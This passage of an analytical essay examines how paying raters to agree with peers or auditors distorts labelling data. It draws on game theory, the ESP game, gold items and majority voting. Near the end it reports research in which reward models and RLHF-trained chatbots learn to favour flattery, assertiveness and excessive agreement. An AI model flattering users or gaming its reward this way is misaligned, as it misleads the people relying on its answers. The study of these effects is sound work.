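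Some scoring systems mix the two kinds of reference answer. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone-app contest in which 426 people competed for cash prizes by classifying ultrasound clips. They looked for B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of lung congestion. Six experts had decided the answers for 195 training clips. For another 1,991 clips, the app adopted the majority answer of its top labellers once enough of them agreed, and used that answer to give feedback to everyone else. It chose the top labellers by their recent accuracy on clips that already had an answer, so matching the crowd's answers could help a person become a top labeller and help set later ones.

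The contest worked well overall. On 198 clips held back for testing, the crowd's combined labels matched the experts' majority 87.9% of the time, against an average of 85.0% for a single expert. The crowd did best on clips without B-lines, the most common answer, where it matched the experts 99.3% of the time. On clips with discrete B-lines it matched them only half the time, compared with 63.9% for single experts, though that difference could be due to chance. Labellers who chose the most common answer when unsure would produce this pattern, but so would amateurs who missed faint lines.

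### A model of the contest

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned Keynes's contest into a model with an exact solution. Each of a very large number of players chooses a number, which the model calls an action. The players want their numbers to be close to the truth and also close to the numbers that others choose. A constant *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on matching the others. Each player's best action is then

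action = (1 − *r*) × E(truth) + *r* × E(average action)

where E means "what this player expects, given everything they know".

This formula could apply to a rater. Suppose a buyer asks for a toxicity score from 0 to 10 and deducts pay in proportion to the square of the gap between the rater's score and a reference answer. The reference is the correct answer to a gold item in a share 1 − *r* of the checks, and the score of another rater picked at random in the remaining share *r*. If the rater cannot tell which check applies, the formula gives the score that loses the least pay on average.

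Each player has two pieces of evidence about the truth. One is a *public signal*, which everyone sees and everyone knows the others see. The other is a *private signal*, which only that player sees, such as a rater's own reading of a comment. Each signal equals the truth plus a random error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. Morris and Shin write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of the private one.

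A player who cared only about the truth would weight the signals by their precision, giving the private one a weight of β/(α + β). In the equilibrium of the game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the weight on private evidence is instead

β(1 − *r*) / (α + β(1 − *r*))

and the rest goes to the public signal.

To derive this result, suppose everyone else puts weight *k* on their private signals and 1 − *k* on the public one. Private errors cancel in a large crowd, so the average action is *k* times the truth plus 1 − *k* times the public signal. The player has to estimate the truth, and their best estimate gives the private signal a weight of β/(α + β). Substituting the average action and this estimate into the first formula gives the private signal a total weight of (1 − *r* + *rk*) × β/(α + β). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal *k*, and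 solving for *k* gives the result. Morris and Shin prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

If α is 1 and β is 4, private evidence is four times as precise as the public signal. The weights then change with *r* as follows.

| Weight on matching others (*r*) | Weight on private evidence | Weight on the public signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
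| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

At *r* = 0.8, the less reliable signal influences a rater's report more than the more reliable one does. If the buyer's posted examples suggest a toxicity of 2 for a comment and the rater's own reading suggests 7, a rater who wants only to be right reports 6.0. With *r* at 0.8, the rater reports 4.2.

The drop comes from Keynes's higher degrees. The rater's best estimate is 6.0. The other raters have also seen the posted examples and will have moved their estimates towards 2, so the rater expects their average estimate to be 5.2. By the same reasoning, the rater expects the others to expect an average of about 4.6. Each further degree is closer to 2, because raters can't see each other's private evidence but all know that everyone has seen the examples. The report of 4.2 is a weighted average of all these guesses.

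Morris and Shin stress that this overreaction doesn't require irrationality or wishful thinking. The effect isn't limited to their formula. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) find that in a broader class of economic models, people respond more strongly to public information when each person gains by moving in the same direction as the others.

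### Guidelines as the public signal

In rating work, the closest thing to a public signal is the guidelines and worked examples that the buyer gives every rater. If the raters are in a beauty contest, they rely too heavily on this material, so any error in it has a larger effect on the labels.

Suppose the worked examples make one kind of comment look one point less toxic than it is. With the precisions used above, the average label is 0.20 points too low when raters want only to be right, and 0.56 points too low when *r* is 0.8. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this error, because they have all seen the same examples. This is a *shared bias*, an error that many raters make in the same direction.

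Raters' private errors do average out when a buyer combines several labels, so the buyer would like each rater to rely on their own reading even more than an honest individual would. Morris and Shin work out the best weight to put on that reading for someone who cares only about the average. With five raters and the same precisions, it is 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an honest rater's best personal estimate and 0.44 for a rater in a contest with *r* at 0.8.

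Under these conditions, poor guidelines can be worse than none. If raters report their honest best estimates, the average squared error of a single label is 0.20. Without guidelines, raters have only their own readings, and the error is 0.25 whatever *r* is. With guidelines and *r* at 0.8, the error is 0.36. The precision of the guidelines would have to be above 2.4, instead of the 1 assumed here, for raters in this contest to do better with them than without.

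Morris and Shin cautioned central banks that their announcements can move markets too much. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that their model favours transparency. Morris and Shin's own algebra partly supports this view. Making an existing public signal slightly more precise reduces accuracy only if the signal is less than an eighth as precise as private evidence, and even then only for some values of *r*. Few buyers' guidelines are likely to be that imprecise compared with one person's reading of a comment. A buyer worried about overreaction should therefore improve the guidelines rather than withhold them, and reduce *r* if possible.

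Guidelines are only loosely comparable to a public signal. When the job is to apply the buyer's rules, the guidelines define the right answer, so raters aren't wrong to rely on them. The comparison fits better when the rules don't cover an item and the rater has only a similar worked example to go on.

A signal is also public only if everyone knows that everyone has seen it. A page of examples that raters must read before starting comes close to this, but a rule deep in a 300-page manual may not, and an auditor's comment to one rater is private. The basic model assumes that private errors are independent, but raters with similar backgrounds may misread a post in the same way. Morris and Shin report broadly similar effects when errors are correlated.

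Most raters also choose between categories, so they can't lower an answer from 6.0 to 4.2. A small change in what a rater expects may therefore leave the label as it was or change it completely.

In the model, raters receive their private evidence without effort, but in real work they have to read the item to get it. Morris and Shin point out that when people give their private information less weight, they have less reason to acquire it, which for a rater means less reason to read carefully.

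### What paying for matches can obtain

In the model, *r* must be below 1, so the truth always has some effect on pay. If pay depends only on matching, *r* is 1 and the truth has no effect. Any answer that everyone gives is then an equilibrium.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, ask what a buyer can learn by paying two people for similar answers. The two people answer the same question separately, and they earn more the closer their answers are. This is a simple form of *peer-agreement pay*, in which a bonus or penalty depends on matching other raters.

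The scheme can obtain *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If both players can always tell dogs from other animals, but only one can recognise a dachshund, it is common knowledge whether a picture shows a dog but not whether the dog is a dachshund. Waggoner and Chen prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. For example, a bird expert who sees a woodcock types "bird" if the species isn't common knowledge. Each player would earn less by giving any other answer, because each knows exactly what the other will say.

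They also prove that no other payment scheme can guarantee more than this if the buyer cannot verify answers and assumes nothing about how the players' information is related. Suppose the bird expert is paired with someone to whom all the pictures look the same. The partner's answers cannot vary with the picture, so the expert's expected payment for each answer is the same whether the picture shows a woodcock or a sparrow. Because the buyer sees only the two reports, no payment rule can make the expert strictly better off for telling the birds apart. *Peer prediction*, a family of payment rules designed to reward honest answers, needs some assumption about how the players' information is related to do better.

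The players don't always settle on common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen give an example with two possible answers, and it applies equally well to raters who judge posts. The raters earn a fixed sum if they agree and nothing if they don't.

| Kind of post | Share of posts | What the first rater can tell | What the second rater can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40% | Harmless | Harmless or coded hate |
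| Coded hate | 35% | Hateful, coded or open | Harmless or coded hate |
| Open hate | 25% | Hateful, coded or open | Hateful |

The first rater always knows whether a post is hateful, but not whether an outsider would notice. The second rater cannot tell coded hate from harmless posts. For a post of either kind, the second rater's honest guess is "harmless", because that is right 53% of the time.

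The first rater now sees a hateful post and considers what the second will say. There is a 58% chance that the hate is coded and that the second rater will say "harmless", so the first rater says "harmless" too, and now does so for every post. The second rater can work this out and does the same, even on openly hateful posts. Both raters are certain that those posts are hateful, but neither says so. The dataset therefore records no hate speech, although 60% of the posts contain it.

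Waggoner and Chen prove that such a chain of reasoning can go wrong whenever the buyer asks for the most likely category, as buyers of labels mostly do, or for a median. When the buyer asks for an average and penalises the squared distance between the answers, the chain always leads to the answer based on common knowledge.

### The ESP game

The best-known real system of this kind is the ESP game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004 to label images on the web. Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, describe the rules. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image and type words. The first word both have typed becomes a label, and the pair scores points and moves on. They have two and a half minutes for 15 images. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

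Nobody told the players to describe the image truthfully. The design relied on the two strangers having only the image in common, so a word they both typed would probably describe it. This mostly worked, but the labels were generic. A player who recognised an oak had little reason to type "oak", since "tree" or "green" was much more likely to match.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) tested how predictable the labels were in *Rethinking the ESP Game* by writing a program that played Google's version without looking at the images. Google's game gave players a list of off-limits words that earlier pairs had agreed on. The program had learnt from past games which labels tend to go together. When "car" and "suv" were off limits, for instance, it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and then matched its partner on "truck". Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81%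 of those with at least one off-limits word.

The labels showed the same tendency. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". Colours made up more than 10% of the off-limits words. Robertson and colleagues add that none of these labels were wrong. But the game lost detail and much of the value of asking a person, since a program that could not see the images could have supplied many of the labels.

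Jain and Parkes explain the generic labels with a model in which players first decide how hard to think, then choose what order to type their words in. A player who makes little effort thinks of only the most common relevant words, while one who makes more effort draws on all of them. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type their most common words first. This holds unless all words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even when the partner thinks hard.

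The points system can change this. Jain and Parkes show that if players prefer matches on rare words, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium, and high effort does too if the points are set suitably. Google had tried something similar by giving between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but Robertson and colleagues found the differences too small. They suggested awarding more points for words that their program found harder to predict, so that "red" would earn few points alongside "sunset" and "sky" but more alongside "face" and "nose". Such rules make the answers more detailed, but each player is still trying to match a partner, and nothing checks whether the word is correct.

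### The same wrong answer from everyone

Players of the ESP game had to type words that could plausibly fit an image, but raters can also agree on something that has nothing to do with the right answer. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) gives the example of a professor who marks no exams but rewards teaching assistants whose marks agree with the others'. If the assistants expect one another to favour neat handwriting, even those who know the subject have a reason to do the same. In another example, about translation, people who speak only one of the languages may assume that similar-sounding words mean the same thing. A bilingual rater who knows that the Spanish word *embarazada* means "pregnant" may still answer "embarrassed" to agree with the majority.

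Their theorem is about algorithms that look for good raters by comparing the raters' labels, without gold items. Some raters are informed, meaning they have evidence about each item, while others have none. All want the algorithm to classify them as informed so that the buyer keeps employing them. They also share a "prejudice", a way of labelling that everybody can follow but is unrelated to the truth. The theorem covers any algorithm that works in the favourable case, when most raters are informed and honest and the uninformed ones answer at random.

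Every such algorithm also has an equilibrium in which all the raters follow the prejudice, because a rater who departs from it when everyone else follows it looks uninformed. The algorithm fails in this case, and the proof shows that no other way of comparing labels would succeed. One dataset could come from informed, honest raters and another from raters who all follow a prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels. Since the algorithm uses only the labels, it must either approve both groups or reject both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

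The theorem shows that the bad equilibrium exists, but the honest outcome is an equilibrium too. Della Penna and Reid leave open which one raters would reach, though they suspect that the more predictable pattern has the advantage. In their formal model, which is looser than their examples, each rater draws a separate prejudiced answer at random, so raters agree only to the extent that the draw favours one label.

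Waggoner and Chen show that, under very weak conditions, any payment scheme without verification has an equilibrium in which the raters' answers don't depend on the items. In the simplest case, everyone picks the first option every time. Experiments are needed to find out whether raters actually behave like this when their pay depends on matching.

### What anchors the game

Scoring by agreement stops being a beauty contest when some of the reference answers are fixed independently of anyone's guess. Della Penna and Reid show that a few correct gold items are enough to remove the equilibrium in which everyone follows a shared prejudice. The prejudiced answers contradict the gold items, which exposes the raters who give them. The buyer can then trust the raters who got the gold items right and use their answers to judge others who labelled the same ordinary items. By repeating this, the buyer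 can judge raters who never saw a gold item, provided that enough of their work overlaps.

Mixing a few gold items into a score based on matching helps much less. In Morris and Shin's model with the precisions used earlier, if 5% of the checks use gold items and the rest use other raters, the weight on private evidence is only 0.17. To raise that weight to 0.70, gold items would have to make up about 58% of the checks. A small stock of gold items therefore helps more when the buyer uses it to decide which raters to trust than when it is one component of the score.

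Scoring auditors against other auditors also requires someone at the top who is known to be truthful. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme in which a truthful supervisor checks a few raters, each of whom checks a few others, and so on down. Each rater shares one task with the person above and is penalized if their answers differ. The raters directly under the supervisor do best by working accurately, so the raters below them have accurate checkers and also do best by working accurately. If the penalty is large enough, accurate work is the only equilibrium, however many levels there are. This result applies to questions with objective answers.

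The scheme works only if raters know which level they are on, because otherwise they can't reason down from the honest supervisor at the top. Suppose there are 1,000 raters, each checker looks at ten people, and nobody knows their own level. If all the others always give the same fixed answer, a rater who joins them has only a 1% chance of being checked by the supervisor and risking a penalty. A rater who gives a different answer because it is true has a 99% chance of being checked by someone who disagrees.

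Gold items anchor a score only while raters cannot recognise them. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that students who mark one another's homework can compare notes and find the assignments that everyone received, which are probably the checks. Gold answers taken from an earlier majority vote have a different weakness. Later raters cannot change these answers, but if the earlier raters were trying to match one another, the later ones are scored against the result of a beauty contest.

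Honest raters can also help keep the majority's answers truthful. Keynes accepted that some serious-minded investors ignore the game and buy what they think is worth owning, and he thought it mattered greatly whether they outweighed the speculators. He doubted that they would, because their work is harder and others see them as eccentric and rash. Raters who answer honestly in a matching game also work harder, and their scores fall when they disagree with the majority. A buyer who removes the lowest scorers may therefore remove some of the honest raters who were keeping the majority truthful.

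With a fixed reference answer, raters no longer have to guess what other raters will guess, but they still have a reason to copy any error they know it contains. In the chain of checkers that de Alfaro and colleagues propose, such an error can pass from each level to the one below. If the answers are numbers and the first-level raters know that the supervisor marks everything one point too high, they save money by doing the same, and so do the raters on the next level, who have to match them.

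## How an auditor's mistakes spread into the labels

An auditor's error can spread without such a chain of checkers, even though the auditor sees only a small part of the work. Raters learn the mistaken rule from the auditor's corrections, and those who resist it fall below the minimum score and lose the job. Newcomers then learn the rule from gold items whose answers follow it.

### One wrong rule in 100,000 labels

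Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 social media posts labeled "hateful" or "harmless". In 4,000 of them, the writer quotes a slur to condemn it. Under the guidelines, these posts are harmless, but the auditor always marks them hateful. The auditor makes no other mistakes. The numbers are illustrative.

Audits cover 5% of the posts, including about 200 that quote a slur, and the auditor mislabels all 200. Raters using their own judgement mislabel 10% of all slur-quoting posts, or 400 posts. If the auditor's verdict replaces the label on every audited post, only another 180 labels change from correct to wrong.

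Now suppose 80% of the raters adopt the auditor's rule and label every post that quotes a slur as hateful. They mislabel all 3,200 such posts they handle, and the other raters mislabel 80 of their 800. That makes 3,280 wrong labels, about eight times as many as before, not counting the auditor's own edits.

The raters have a good reason to adopt the rule. If they agree with the auditor on 97% of the other posts, their expected agreement scores are

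own judgement: 0.96 × 97% + 0.04 × 10% = 93.5%

auditor's rule: 0.96 × 97% + 0.04 × 100% = 97.1%

With a minimum score of 95%, the rater who follows the guidelines fails and the one who follows the auditor passes.

| | All raters use their own judgement | 80% adopt the auditor's rule | All adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on slur-quoting posts | 400 | 3,280 | 4,000 |
| Average agreement score | 93.5% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
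| Correct labels, all posts | 96.7% | 93.8% | 93.1% |

The auditor is wrong about these posts, so each label that changes from right to wrong now matches the auditor's and raises the agreement score. A buyer who watches only the score would think the raters were improving.

The error spreads because it is consistent. If the auditor got half of these posts wrong at random, they would match a rater half the time whatever the rater answered, so the rater would gain nothing by changing their answers.

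### Raters learn the rule from corrections

If a rater labels 2,000 posts, the auditor checks about 100 of them. About four of those quote a slur, so an honest rater sees three or four mistaken corrections. The rater may not notice the pattern if the auditor only marks the labels "wrong", but will learn the whole rule at once if the auditor adds a note that any post containing a slur is hateful.

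Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested how gold items shape raters' answers to other questions. Raters saw a search query and a product from an online shop, and chose between "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam". They first had to pass a quiz of 20 gold items, and more gold items followed during the work. Each time they missed one, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it.

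The researchers split 255 people among five versions of the job that differed only in their gold items. "Not Matching" was the answer to 8% of the gold items in one version and 84% in another, with the other three in between. It was the right answer 83% of the time in the ordinary work.

Raters answered "Not Matching" more readily when more of the gold items had that answer. They recognised 70% of the true "Not Matching" results in the version with the fewest such gold items and 83% in the version with the most. Their individual accuracy also rose, from 69% to 79%, because the gold items now resembled the real work. But a majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the version with the most even mix of gold items, and reached only 85% when the mix resembled that of the real work. Le and colleagues suggest that raters who expect one answer are more likely to miss the exceptions, and a vote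 can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

The gold answers in this experiment were correct but skewed. The groups were also small, as 17 to 37 people passed the quiz in each version. The quiz may have selected raters as well as taught them, because someone who always answered "Not Matching" would have got 84% of the gold items right in one version and 8% in another.

Psychologists have tested the effect of wrong feedback, though in memory tasks rather than rating work. In *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions*, people had to say whether they had seen an item before. When they wrongly said yes, the experimenters told them "Correct!" about 70% of the time, and over the session they became more willing to say yes. *The Effects of Feedback on Memory Strategies of Younger and Older Adults* describes a study in which Han and Dobbins praised people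 either for recognising items they hadn't seen or for failing to recognise items they had, and people made more of whichever error was praised.

*The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* reports a larger experiment, with more than 600 people. People falsely told that they were recognising things they had never seen became more cautious than a control group, while those falsely told that they were missing things became less cautious.

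These results make the first channel plausible, but they don't show how strong it is in rating work. People in a memory experiment have little to check the feedback against, while a rater can reread the post and the guidelines. But a rater who still disagrees after rereading them has a financial reason to follow the auditor anyway. None of these experiments measured how many raters adopt an auditor's wrong rule, so the 80% in the example is an assumption.

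### Raters who resist lose the job

With only 100 audits, a rater's score depends partly on luck. Under the example's assumptions, a rater who follows their own judgement has about a 64% chance of scoring below 95%, against 7% for one who conforms. Over three such reviews, the first rater has a 95% chance of failing at least once, and the second has a 19% chance.

Removing these raters can also change labels they have already submitted. If a buyer replaced their work after failed audits, as Appen does after failed gold items, the new labels would come from raters who had passed. Most of those raters follow the auditor's rule, so wrong labels would replace correct ones.

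The closest evidence from rating work comes from a review by Munir and colleagues, who find that buyers often choose raters for their past accuracy and for how little they disagree with others. Agreement may therefore be high partly because raters who disagreed lost their jobs. But they don't report how many of those raters had been right.

An assessor's mistakes can turn a pass into a fail. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) compared what examiners said about medical students in a virtual-reality clinical exam with records of what the students had done, and found 104 errors, 53 of which affected grades. Correcting those 53 lowered the pass mark from 46.3% to 45.2% and moved one student from fail to pass. One student is too few to show how often this happens, and the exam didn't involve raters.

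A buyer could measure wrongful removal by asking someone who hasn't seen the auditor's verdicts to judge the disputed labels again. *Brexit Means Brexit* used a similar check, reviewing the removed raters' work by hand, but to find careless raters rather than mistakes in the reference answers.

### Newcomers learn the error from gold items

Audited posts are a convenient source of gold items because they already have a reference answer. If the buyer in the example picks 50 of them at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one quotes a slur and has the wrong answer. A single wrong item is unlikely to make a good newcomer fail the entry quiz. But if the buyer shows the reference answer with a reason, as Appen normally does, everyone who misses the item is taught the wrong rule, even after the auditor has left.

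Buyers can often catch a wrong gold item by noticing that many raters miss it, but this check works best before the error has spread. At first, 90% of raters would miss this item, which should attract attention. Once 80% of raters have adopted the auditor's rule, only 18% would miss it, and it would look like an ordinary question that a few careless people get wrong.

Worked examples can shape data even when nobody pays raters to follow them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions and other texts that online workers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in each dataset's instructions followed the same simple wording pattern, and so did about 61% of the items the workers then wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

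Parmar and colleagues also collected data for two of the tasks without showing workers any examples, and the patterns became much rarer. This suggests that the examples, and not just the nature of the task, had produced them. But these workers were writing questions, where copying is easy and isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas a rater who copies a wrong gold item has to go against their own judgment of the item they are rating.

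### How often reference answers are wrong

All three channels start with a wrong reference answer. The closest public measurements of such errors come from the answer keys of datasets that researchers use to test AI systems. In these keys, as in gold items, somebody settled the answers in advance.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers checked each one the researchers selected. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings, and was about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The errors were mostly systematic, so raters could learn them. In a few cases, all five workers agreed on a correction that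 was also wrong.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that the original and corrected labels differed for 8.1% of 30,908 ImageNet images.

Newer tests for AI systems ask much harder questions, and audits have found many more faults in them. One of these tests, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. The audit found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

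For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then had experts check the whole exam. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Many of the faults were in the question's wording rather than the answer. On questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong, eight AI models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs. Part of that gain may come from clearer questions, but where the answer key was wrong, the old scoring had marked correct answers as mistakes, just as a wrong gold item marks a careful rater's correct label as a mistake.

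Expert checking doesn't remove all such faults:

- FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, its makers corrected or removed 42% of them because of errors.
- Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, OpenAI found. Since the audit targeted suspicious problems, the rate for the whole set of 500 may be much lower, but it is at least 16%.
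- *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had an expert look at 50 questions that a statistical method had flagged, and the expert found 16 faulty ones that an earlier revision had missed.

In the broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 tests and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment. These faults include unclear instructions and missing software as well as wrong answers. The agent also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 of its findings by hand, eight were clearly right.

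Experts have mostly agreed with other answer keys. *HEART-Bench* (2026) asked three experts to answer 176 multiple-choice questions without seeing the key. All three chose its answer on 157 of them, two of the three did so on the other 19, and a fourth expert upheld the key each time. How often reviewers change a label also depends on the kind of label. When people reviewed 1,000 records of AI agents' actions for *ATBench* (2026), they changed only five verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" but made 165 changes to the labels for type of risk.

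The 4% in the worked example is therefore believable for some kinds of work, but the rates for very hard exams are a poor guide to the rates for simple labels. Buyers have to measure the rate for their own gold items.

An auditor's error can be hard to define when a question calls for judgement. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), three of the paper's authors relabelled 50 cases in which AI judges had disagreed about stories based on real events. When the dispute was over whether a change to the facts was legitimate, all three gave the same label in only one case in ten, and their kappa was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. One author considered almost all of these changes acceptable creative licence, while another considered most of them distortions. The AI judges had already disagreed on these cases, so ordinary items would produce more agreement. But a rater with many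 such cases could pass if one of these authors audited the work and fail if another did.

Disagreement between auditors can limit the spread of an error. If each rater's work goes to several auditors who apply different rules, the corrections conflict and raters don't settle on a single rule. If each rater always has the same auditor, the raters may split into groups that follow different rules. A buyer can detect this by having two auditors check the same items, unless both have learnt the same mistake.

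### Why a vote cannot remove a shared error

Many buyers ask several people to label each item and take the majority answer. In the example, a rater using their own judgement mislabels a slur-quoting post 10% of the time, while a majority of three such raters, labelling independently, mislabels it only 2.8% of the time. Once 80% of the raters have adopted the auditor's rule, a rater picked at random mislabels these posts 82% of the time, a majority of three about 91%, and a majority of five 96%.

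The result holds whenever more than about 44% of the raters have adopted the rule, not only at 80%. Above that share, a single label on these posts is wrong more often than right, and adding raters makes the majority answer worse. If 30% have adopted the rule, voting still helps, but it only reduces the error rate from 37% to 31%.

Agreement between two raters is misleading for the same reason. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question:

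P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the judges' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. With 80% adoption, each rater in the example is wrong on about 6.2% of all posts. If two raters' errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 0.4% of posts. They are both wrong on 2.8% because their mistakes fall on the same kind of post.

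Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to AI models that judged whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely reduced the share of false statements that both accepted, so a buyer can't count on a second AI auditor from another company to catch what the first one misses.

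Larger panels have the same weakness. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a panel of *k* judges removes as much bias as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is now the correlation between the judges' biases. If similar training has raised ρ to 0.9, twelve judges remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's answers become steadier without becoming much more accurate.

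In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted which of two versions of something would do better in a real trial. The judges agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the actual results, and 16 votes from one judge gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

A more sophisticated approach weights raters by how reliable they seem. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records without knowing the true answers. In rating work, software can start with the majority answer for each item and compare each rater's labels with these provisional answers to estimate how often the rater confuses one label with another. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats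 both steps until the estimates stabilize.

This can correct a rater who makes a mistake the others don't, such as calling every joke hateful, because the other raters' answers reveal it. But *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes raters' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Under that assumption, several raters are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that they are right.

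The assumption that raters make mistakes independently fails when several of them follow the same mistaken rule from an auditor. Suppose three raters label a post that quotes a slur, two following the auditor and one following the guidelines. The software has already compared the raters with the majority and estimated that the first two are 97% accurate and the third 93.5%. If it treats both labels as equally common, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are (0.97/0.03)² divided by 0.935/0.065, or about 73 to 1. The third rater's label gets less weight because that rater correctly disagreed with the majority on earlier posts of this kind.

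Better software would not fix this, because the same labels can come from raters who are right or from raters who share an error, as in Della Penna and Reid's proof. If 82% of the labels on one kind of post are "hateful", the posts could be harmless and the raters wrong 82% of the time, or the posts could be hateful and the raters wrong 18% of the time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI judges: an error they all share can't be detected from their scores or disagreements without an outside reference or a further assumption. For most buyers, the obvious outside reference is the auditor, but in this example the auditor is the source of the error.

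*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes another case in which the method fails and a simple majority vote does better. Each rater is an expert on one of two kinds of item and knows nothing about the other, but the method gives each rater a single set of error rates.

Checks for contradictions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can reveal an error even when nobody knows which statement is true. But a model that accepts only the false statement passes the check. Similarly, a rater who calls every post that quotes a slur hateful, and would deny that any of them is harmless, passes every such check.

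### From labels to reward models and chatbots

Wrong labels can also affect the *reward model*, which learns to predict raters' choices and helps train the chatbot. Lambert warns that subtle biases in raters' choices can easily reach the final model. The evidence for this is about habits that many raters share, not rules that an auditor taught them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one response contained a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models trained on the dataset scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of these pairs. The two percentages come from different pairs, so they don't show that training increased the preference for structure.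 On the specially written pairs, the models favored structure at a rate fairly close to people's.

The gap was wider for other features. On the specially written pairs, people on average slightly disliked length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, taken together (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model's choices favoured them (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models with added examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost. The average gap between how often the models preferred such responses and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that a reward model's preferences depend on its training labels.

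A confident tone may spread in a similar way. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared ordinary raters' error reports with their own careful checks and found that raters missed more factual errors when a response sounded assertive. Llama 2, which was trained on many human preferences, also sounded more assertive than other models whose responses were rated similar in quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which some kinds of flattery and excessive agreement increased after training on human feedback, possibly because raters had preferred agreeable answers.

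The evidence on systematic labelling errors comes from simpler models. Northcutt and colleagues looked at test images with wrong labels and found that larger image-recognition models had learnt the mistakes. These models were more likely than smaller ones to give the same wrong label, and less likely to give the corrected one. Parmar and colleagues trained language models on items with the common wording patterns. The smaller models scored 55.9 on test items with those patterns and 42.2 on items without them.

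None of these studies followed an auditor's mistake from the corrections to the raters' labels and then into a trained model. A developer could do this by giving two groups of raters the same guidelines and items but auditors with different rules, then training a reward model on each group's labels. Any consistent difference between the two models on the disputed kind of item would come from the auditors. If the developer then used one of these models to choose new gold items, raters could learn the auditor's rule from those items without further audits.

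## What experiments show about paying raters to match

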